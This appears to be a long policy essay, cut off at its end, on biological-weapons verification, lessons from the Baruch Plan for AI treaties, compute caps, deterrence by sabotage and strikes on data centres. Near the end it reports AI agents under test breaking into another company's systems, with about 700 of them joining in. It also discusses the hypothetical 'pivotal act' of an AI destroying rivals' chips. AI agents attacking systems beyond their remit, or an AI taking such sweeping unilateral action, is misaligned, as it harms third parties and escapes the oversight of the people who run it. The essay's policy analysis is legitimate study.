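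A small batch of a chemical weapon made for an assassination is much harder to find than an arsenal, so inspectors looking for one face a problem similar to that of verifying a biological ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it. But no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments seem to have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a challenge in return. They would probably have been just as reluctant to request investigations under a biological protocol, especially as its council would have had to vote in favour of each one.

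### The working group of 2022

After the talks collapsed in 2001, the parties avoided negotiating verification for two decades. In 2022 their ninth review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group had 60 working days over four years and could decide only by consensus.

The group hoped to finish in December 2025, the year of the convention's fiftieth anniversary, but by then it had agreed on only about half of its draft report. The annual meeting of the parties that followed achieved even less. Since 2022, Russia's objections to the rules on how observers may take part have prevented any substantive annual meeting.

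At the next session, in February 2026, there was clear consensus that the 2027 review conference should set up another group, devoted to compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes two disputes about what that group should do. Some governments said that verification had to be legally binding to be effective, while others wanted to combine binding and voluntary measures. The United States wanted verification to cover only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty. Some wanted to include Article X, on scientific exchange, which could in principle mean asking inspectors whether a rich country had unfairly refused to export equipment such as a fermenter.

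An article by Littlewood and Lentzos, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, describes a choice between a traditional treaty with mandatory inspections and a more flexible system that countries could opt into. An opt-in system would be easier to start, but it would leave out the countries that others most want to inspect.

On the first day of the August 2026 session, delegations objected in public to wording they had accepted in private. The session then went better, and by the end they had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreed text included nearly all the points on what the verification talks might cover, and a paragraph on improving the yearly declarations.

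The percentage makes an agreement look closer than it is. The parties can withdraw their consent to any paragraph if they do not accept the whole report, and they have left the hardest questions until last. These include how far future bodies will need consensus, what the annual meetings may decide, and whether a country may refuse to export equipment that could help to make weapons. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the export question as deeply contested. Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections, but in August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" and opposed a plan to accept money from donors that are not parties, such as the European Union.

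Iran submitted the only working paper available when the August session opened. It proposed banning attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. The request was understandable, since Iran's nuclear sites had been bombed twice in just over a year. Fear of attack could discourage countries from declaring their biological facilities too.

The working group has five days of meetings left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting of the parties, from 14 to 16 December, is then due to set the dates of the tenth review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", though he was optimistic about reaching one. But even complete success in December would only lead to more talks about verification. The next review conference after 2027 is not due until 2032,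 so inspections are unlikely to begin soon.

### The American proposal to use AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the protocol, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no accompanying plan.

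The United States gave more detail at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. His government submitted no working paper on the subject to that month's session. In the negotiations of February and August 2026, its known contributions on verification were about the scope and legal status of any future system.

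In a sensible, modest version of the proposal, described in Georgetown Security Studies Review, software could compare a country's declarations with scientific papers, trade data and other public information in many languages, and identify omissions without a site visit. This would make the declarations more useful with little political difficulty. NTI, which welcomed Trump's announcement, had already recommended using AI to look for signs of illicit work.

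Such software could not determine what the anthrax in a closed building was for. It would also have Veldia's problem of 50 false alarms for each real one. A government planning to cheat could keep its work out of the public record, and Russia or China would be unlikely to accept an accusation from an American system they could not examine.

Fluegel accepts most of the technical objections but thinks diplomats should have used the speech to get Washington more involved. His advice was reasonable in December 2025, though he already thought the opportunity was passing, and little has come of it since.

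### Who is accused now?

In its 2024 report on arms control compliance, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes, in breach of the convention. It said only that China was doing work with possible weapons uses and had not shown that it had ended an old programme, and that Iran had not given up its intention to do offensive research. All four governments deny having such programmes.

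The published report gave little of the evidence behind these judgements, so outsiders cannot test them. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) says that Russia and North Korea are "known" to have active programmes, which is stronger than the public evidence allows. The claim about Russia has some historical support, because Russia never fully accounted for the programme it inherited from the Soviet Union. But in 2003 American intelligence was also confident, wrongly, that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme.

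In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia made an accusation of its own, claiming that the United States was running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that these were public health laboratories, which the United States had helped to make safer. Russia called a formal consultation under Article V, which ended without agreement, and then became the first country to use the complaint procedure in Article VI. That November, only Russia and China voted in the Security Council for an investigation. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

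Fluegel calls the Russian claims disinformation, and Russia produced no convincing evidence for them. Even so, the episode shows how badly the procedure works. Three permanent members, one of them the accused, voted down an investigation of a charge they called false. Independent inspectors might have refuted it within weeks. Without an investigation, there are no independent findings to cite when Russia repeats the charge.

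### Has the ban made a difference?

No country says that it has biological weapons or claims a right to them, whereas most countries with nuclear weapons say so openly. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, points out that over the past half-century biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit.

The behaviour of the cheats supports him to some extent. The Soviet Union and Iraq went to great trouble to disguise their programmes, and Russia would not bother to accuse the United States of having one if the charge carried no shame. But a government may also hide a programme because it fears sanctions or attack, or because a biological weapon works better if the enemy has no vaccine ready.

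A more serious objection is that most countries might have done without biological weapons anyway. Nixon gave them up before there was a treaty, largely because his officials saw little military use for them, and Britain had stopped even earlier. The record of chemical weapons supports this objection. The ban on them has inspectors and nearly universal membership, but Syria still used them repeatedly because they helped it in a war. If shame and law were the main restraints, governments should use chemical weapons less than biological ones, because the chemical ban is better policed.

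Biological weapons are also harder to make than the equipment suggests. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examines the American and Soviet programmes and smaller efforts, including those of Iraq and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that much of the skill required is tacit, meaning people learn it by working together for years and cannot get it from written instructions. Soviet managers had to send experienced people to the new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk because the recipe alone was not enough. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s harmed nobody as far as investigators could tell. One mistake was using a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. The cult then turned to sarin and killed more than a dozen people.

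Her argument explains the failures of small groups and poorly run states better than the restraint of rich ones. Germany, Japan or Sweden could surely have made germ weapons by now if their governments had spent decades trying. They must have held back because they saw little value in the weapons, thought them wrong, or both. These motives are hard to separate because armies rarely study the uses of a weapon they are not allowed to have.

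Ouagrham-Gormley's work also suggests that even an unverified ban can hinder a government that cheats, because it has to keep its weapons programme secret. Tacit skills spread when scientists talk freely, move between laboratories and learn from each other's failures. A secret programme slows this down because it has to divide its staff into compartments and lie to many of them. The Soviet Union overcame the handicap by spending heavily for twenty years, but few governments could or would do the same.

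The ban has probably had a moderate effect. It gave governments with little interest in biological weapons a reason not to pursue them, and it made the work slower and riskier for others. But it did not stop the Soviet Union, the one great power that badly wanted them.

How long this lasts depends partly on whether the craft stays difficult. A 2025 laboratory study tested whether AI chatbots helped novices with biological work. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice. So a lack of tacit skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. Better chatbots might remove some of the other obstacles, and those in the study are already more than a year old.

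## What do proposals for AI treaties take from the Baruch Plan and the weapons ban?

Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have taken more warnings than designs from the Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention. They treat the plan as evidence of what great powers will refuse, and the convention as evidence of what happens without inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. Superintelligence here means AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The draft would leave AI computers with their owners, send inspectors to watch the computers, and give the United States and China a veto over almost every decision.

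### What Zaidi and Dafoe learned from 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study was the first full attempt to draw advice about AI from the history of the Baruch Plan. They argue that plans which normally sound extreme can become official policy when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Both conditions held in 1945, after Hiroshima and a world war. The shock made people take international control seriously, but it did not make them willing to accept the sacrifices it required. In surveys that September, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent doubted that the United States could keep it for long.

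Some officials supported international control of atomic energy for cynical reasons. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department instead of losing it to Congress. Others expected the talks to please voters and hoped to blame Moscow if they failed. Zaidi and Dafoe still think a plan may need such supporters, because they tend to hold power. They are probably right, but these supporters gave up quickly once the negotiations stalled. A government that endorses an AI treaty may also just want credit for trying, so its willingness to admit inspectors early would be better evidence of commitment than its speeches.

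Secrecy did harm by hiding mistakes from the people who could have corrected them. General Groves overestimated how long the American nuclear monopoly would last, partly because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium. He could not mention this effort, and secrecy rules silenced scientists who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner. In January 1946 military planners assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

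Openness also had drawbacks. Groves approved an official account of the bomb project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation, which helped Soviet scientists.

Zaidi and Dafoe also want technical experts to learn politics. Oppenheimer largely wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report because the others on the committee knew little about atomic energy. Then Truman, who privately called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist", gave Baruch the power to rewrite it, and the scientists had no effective response. They were also putting much of their effort into a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run American atomic energy.

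This is sensible advice for getting a proposal heard, but Zaidi and Dafoe themselves conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan in 1946.

### What later comparisons add

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but thinks the comparison is still useful because it supplies a vocabulary for rivalry between states, helps people avoid repeating plans that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. She also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

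That defence makes the analogy very hard to fault, because similarities and differences both count in its favour. Her selection is also biased towards writers who had already found the nuclear case instructive. The review is better evidence of how people use the comparison than of whether it has improved policy.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, say the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to make American dominance permanent, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until these powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

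Toby Ord, also in the review, notes that Soviet spies got secrets out of the wartime bomb project despite its strict security. He concludes that a developer should not put off safety work until the last moment in the belief that its rivals are far behind.

Wasil and colleagues compared five arrangements for dual-use technologies and concluded that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention is their main example of a treaty that suffered without it. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their conclusion, but Syria went on using chemical weapons under a treaty with inspectors, so verification alone is not enough.

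They also examined the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate their export controls by consensus. Other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. A list for AI chips would go out of date faster than one for most weapons, so it could soon become useless if a single member could block updates.

### A Baruch Plan for AI

The closest counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority would be one international project with the sole right to build the most advanced AI. Wasil and colleagues mention several proposals for a joint project focused on safety, including the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all mental tasks. Hatz reports that in 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international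 control, while admitting that countries would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty.

Under a full monopoly, the international project would own the dangerous work and governments would forbid it everywhere else. A large private project would then be illegal whatever its owners intended, so inspectors would not have to judge motives, which was the main attraction of the 1946 design.

Seizure would be a worse problem than it was under the Baruch Plan. A country that took over the Authority's plutonium plant would still have needed about a year to make a bomb. A spy who copied the weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that make it up, could take the finished product without anyone noticing. The order of the steps would also be as contentious as in 1946. Either the leading companies would have to hand over their models before they could be sure that nobody was building a rival in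 secret, or everyone else would have to stop while those companies kept their lead.

Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because they think an international body would not know how to control superintelligence any better than a company does. They would allow one later, after years of successful safety research.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a serious threat to human survival. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both of which rely on inspectors. The institute's draft also draws on both treaties, in much more detail.

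Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the draft's main limit is on that number. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. An international body would have to approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, while smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but any further training of them would be limited to 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have forbidden its training.

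Companies and governments would still own their chips, but they could not keep a group of them equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would first locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use and intelligence work. Inspectors would then have constant physical access to the chips, at least until engineers developed reliable devices to monitor them.

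The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. This is its most intrusive part, but the limits on chips would not work for long without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a developer would need less than one chip for work that now takes 16, and inspectors would have to start watching ordinary computers.

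An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. Either country could veto decisions by the Council's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The draft therefore has a procedure for moving the line between safe and dangerous work, which the American consultants of 1946 left unfinished.

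### How does the draft answer 1946 and 1972?

The draft handles the problem of purpose much as the consultants did. It assumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. An inspector would only need to show that the training took place, whereas an inspector under the Biological Weapons Convention would have to show what the work was for.

The draft treaty's veto is the opposite of Baruch's policy. The veto is realistic, because neither the United States nor China would let the other outvote it on something so important. But the Council must approve challenge inspections, which the draft borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the consensus rule in the draft's third article, either government could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Soviet Union had the same protection in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues partly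 make up for this by encouraging each country to check on the other with its own intelligence agencies. They admit that verification could expose sensitive information, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe would remain.

The limits on research would be harder to verify than the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, because it had a huge staff and yet no senior insider defected until 1989.

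The draft orders its steps better than either Baruch or Gromyko did. It would begin with transparency and confidence-building and add stricter limits later. Neither side has a monopoly to give up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Zaidi and Dafoe think a bargain might have been possible in 1946 if circumstances had been very different, and equal power between the two sides is one of the differences they list. AI may therefore be a slightly better case, although a close race also gives each side hope of winning.

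Countries that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions or, eventually, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up benefits from better AI and that its surveillance could help authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will for it does not exist.

### More gradual controls

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz summarises, starts from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech instead of the Baruch Plan. Participating governments would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely, and jointly restrict supplies of chips and other essentials to countries that stayed out. Companies would keep their models and data centres, and national regulators would do much of the checking.

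A group of willing countries could start this without settling the whole future of AI, so it avoids the argument over stages that divided Baruch and Gromyko. But it shares the Non-Proliferation Treaty's problem of fairness, because the countries that make the technology would decide who else could have it. If China stayed outside, it would also leave out the country the United States most wants to restrain. Emery-Xu and colleagues have a similar idea called "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of countries under agreed rules on its use.

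Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more cautious still. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they suggest that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. In the meantime they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

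The Soviet declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention show how little such measures can prove. The measures may still help two governments that want to avoid an accident, even if they do little to expose cheating.

### Are chips like uranium?

Most of these proposals depend on chips being a chokepoint, as uranium was supposed to be in 1946. The comparison has some basis, since AI chips are physical objects that are expensive and that few companies can make. Taiwan produces most of them, which complicates diplomacy because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

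| | Fissile material | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Large, specialised plants | A few specialised factories |
| Detection | Gives off radiation and leaves traces | Chips give off no radiation, though large data centres use a lot of power |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed for a given bomb design | Falls about threefold a year for a given level of ability |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model |
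| Civilian use when control was proposed | Almost none in 1946 | Already widespread |

The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a model, unlike a bomb, can be copied, so one leak or public release can put it beyond control. Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on chips, accept that copying has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls. Restricting chips can limit what people train next and, to some extent, how widely they run a model, but it cannot recall a model that is already on thousands of computers. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model.

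Another difference is that private companies now lead AI development, so a government that signed a treaty would have to impose it on them by law. In 1946 the American government owned the bomb and the plants that made it, so it could at least offer to hand them over. The United States objected to the biological weapons protocol in 2001 partly because drug companies feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies would have similar secrets to protect.

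Many customers would side with them, because people already use AI in a large part of the economy. The draft treaty tries to limit the disruption by allowing existing models and narrow uses such as self-driving cars, but it would still stop the improvements that investors and many users expect. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI looks closer to biotechnology than to nuclear energy, because its dangerous uses are hard to recognise and its harmless uses are widespread.

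Finally, no event has shown the danger of AI as Hiroshima showed that of the atomic bomb. In 1946 people disagreed about who should have the bomb, but everyone knew what it could do. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a remarkably high share, but most respondents put the chance lower. Governments are unlikely to accept foreign inspectors to guard against a danger that experts rate so differently.

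### Could inspectors verify a limit on computing?

Arms inspectors have usually had something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show in advance what harm an AI model might do. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence all experts would accept.

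The draft treaty avoids that problem by measuring the computing. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification found that this could make verification no harder than what nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments develop the methods in time. Scher and colleagues say that techniques for checking chips remotely are still at an early stage, and that a cheat could probably defeat them if inspectors did not know where the chips were.

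Inspectors would find large sites much more easily than small ones. The biggest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts and are visible from space. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric kettles, and would fit in a cupboard.

Suppose that Veldia, the invented country of earlier sections, joins the treaty and then secretly misuses a group of 16 H100s, which it may keep without inspection. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, but in practice Veldia gets about half of that:

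16 × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 125 million seconds, or about four years

Four years is too slow to be much of a threat, so the limit on chips works for new models. But Veldia could download an existing model and train it further. It would pass the lower limit of 10²³ operations in about five months, without owning more chips than the treaty allows. Veldia might also run several such groups of chips in different cities. The numbers in the draft are only first guesses, as Scher and colleagues say, but lowering the limit on chips would bring many more universities and small companies under inspection.

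### Where governments and companies stand

By the autumn of 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government had accepted anything like these limits, although the companies had become more worried. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The research group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack was alarming, but far less serious than the destruction of a city.

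On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators, a step it could take alone, and OpenAI promised to match it. The Associated Press reported that month in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that President Trump had ruled out holding the technology back.

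Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of those measures caps the size of a training run or lets another country check anything. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it is weaker than even the Biological Weapons Convention, which binds the governments that join. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

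The talks with China matter more for a treaty. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the two governments may not have the same danger in mind. The incident channel is the kind of confidence-building measure that Fujimoto and Benz recommend, and it could help in an emergency even if the two sides never agree on a limit.

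## What do past strikes suggest about using force against an AI programme?

Past strikes suggest that a single attack on an AI programme would delay dangerous AI by months, not years. Other developers are close behind the leader, and a trained model can survive the loss of the building where it was trained. Some writers hope that the threat of sabotage would be enough. Others have proposed a single act by which a powerful AI would stop all its rivals, or a treaty that governments would enforce with air strikes as a last resort.

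### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed a kind of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics.

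They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate its rivals, and perhaps make their nuclear weapons useless. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it would not do so, and would therefore want to disrupt the project before it succeeded. They probably could, because the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily.

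Governments would watch each other's chips, data centres and scientists, at first by spying and later perhaps through agreed inspections. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors rather than just helping human researchers. Rivals would begin with mild interference and escalate if the project continued. Physical attacks on data centres would be among the most extreme steps.

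Hendrycks and Khoja expect restraint because a government that foresaw its rivals wrecking its project would see little point in paying for it. It might prefer to let them see its work, as long as it could also see theirs. To make mistakes less likely, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to explain in advance what they would respond to and how. The original proposal also recommended building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

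MAIM is meant to hold for some years, until governments can reach a verifiable agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this kind of standoff may arise by default.

### Would a threat be enough?

Under mutual assured destruction, a country that had already suffered a nuclear attack could still destroy the attacker. The threat worked even though carrying it out would have saved nobody. MAIM relies on the attack itself to stop the project, not on the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Five months after they wrote that, the United States went to war with Iran again, and inspectors still cannot account for the enriched uranium.

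Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a country would lose its project whether it stopped or its rivals sabotaged it, so it may as well try. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence, likewise thinks sabotage would do too little damage to deter a determined country.

Suppose that superintelligence would be worth 100 points to Veldia, the invented country of earlier sections, and that an attack by its rivals would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project. If Veldia would lose only 5 points in wasted spending when it fails, trying brings an average gain of 5.5 points, so Veldia tries. If it would lose 20 points, trying brings an average loss of 8, so it gives up. But if the attack has only a 50 per cent chance of success, Veldia gains 40 points on average even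 with the larger loss. The threat therefore deters Veldia only if the attack is likely to work and would also do enough damage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country that continued its project despite the threat. The country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. Its refusal to negotiate would also show others what it intended. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a project that the threat had failed to prevent, and stopping it would then require a successful attack.

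Such threats have had mixed results. Saddam Hussein expected Israel to attack his reactor and went ahead with it, and Iran kept enriching uranium through years of warnings. North Korea froze its plutonium work in 1994 after the United States had prepared to attack, but it also got a promise of energy and economic aid. Threats seem to work better with an offer attached. Fear of attack may also have kept some governments from starting a programme, and those cases would not appear in the record.

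Countries can also use deterrence to protect data centres. Hatz describes a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. If China or the United States made such a threat and others believed it, MAIM would be much less effective.

### When should a rival act, and how would it know?

Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier limits if they could monitor each other better. They also argue that a threshold doesn't have to be exact. American generals have said they might retaliate against a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive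 it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat.

That example is of limited help, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down and the two sides would disagree only about how serious it was. A laboratory could hand over its research to AI systems gradually, and outsiders might not notice when the research no longer depended on any human.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of a rival's progress because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. At least a dozen American laboratories were working on advanced models, some of them at several sites. A country that feared sabotage would also have good reason to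 spread false information about its progress.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack needlessly, or miss a new design and act too late. If each side believes that the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. Spying would add to the tension, because agents sent to measure a rival's progress could also steal its methods.

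Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They are partly right, since governments would spy on each other and misjudge what they saw under any policy. But a false alarm is more dangerous if governments have agreed beforehand that such an alarm justifies sabotage. Intelligence agencies have misjudged weapons programmes before, even though large nuclear plants are easier to interpret than software. In 1964 the CIA expected China's first nuclear test in six to eight months, but it happened the next day. In 2003 American intelligence agencies were confident that Iraq had weapons programmes it had already ended.

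### Attacking a nuclear power

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of any attempt to gain total dominance through superintelligence, and they regard sabotage as self-defence. The law on preventive force does not support that view, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand the danger. Attitudes to past strikes have varied with the target. Foreign governments objected much less to the bombing of Syria's secret reactor than to the raid on Osirak.

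The risk of war is harder to dismiss. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them, but China and the United States, the main countries MAIM would have to restrain, can both respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. President Johnson decided against attacking China's nuclear plants in 1964, before China had a bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a nuclear-armed country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

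A government could limit the risk by using only mild interference, but this is less likely to stop another government that is determined to continue. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, killed nobody and did not start a war. But it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years at most, and possibly by almost nothing.

### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it would not be enough for the leading developer to hold back, because someone less careful would soon build a dangerous system. He concluded that the first group able to build a very powerful AI safely would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one action large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

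His usual example is an AI that destroys all the specialised chips used to train other AIs. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. A pivotal act need not be violent. Another hypothetical example is running simulated copies of fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed, so they could work out how to control AI before anyone else needed the answer.

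This is the purest version of a decisive act in the debate about AI. But an AI that could do such a thing could also do enormous harm, so its builders would already need to have solved much of the problem of controlling it. Yudkowsky accepts this and argues that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues against relying on a single act. It says that many people and institutions could together move the world onto a safer path, and that although they would be harder to coordinate, nobody would have to take such extreme risks. An earlier article by the same author argued that merely intending a pivotal act does damage. A company known to be planning to disable everyone else's computers would give its competitors and their governments good reason to stop it first.

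### A treaty backed by air strikes

Yudkowsky made a separate proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time magazine in March 2023. He wanted governments to agree to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban.

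Some readers took this as a call for nuclear war. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant conventional weapons and had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He also wanted countries outside the agreement to know in advance that its members would act, because a war could start by accident if a government wrongly expected them to back down.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a milder version, in which members would disrupt a superintelligence project only if export controls and sanctions had failed.

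Force would have to achieve much less under these proposals than under MAIM. If the United States, China and most other countries had joined the treaty, the likely target would be a weaker state with one large data centre and no way to buy more chips. That resembles Syria in 2007, which had a single reactor. The bombing of that reactor is the best example of a successful strike. Using force would be much harder if China or the United States refused to join, or left later. Bertrand Russell's idea of threatening war to make Moscow accept the Baruch Plan had the same weakness, because the Soviet Union was both the country that most needed persuading and the one most able to fight back.

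### What would a strike on a data centre destroy?

The largest AI data centres are impossible to hide, and an air force could damage them. In September 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, by the research group Epoch AI, ranked Colossus 2 first among those in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

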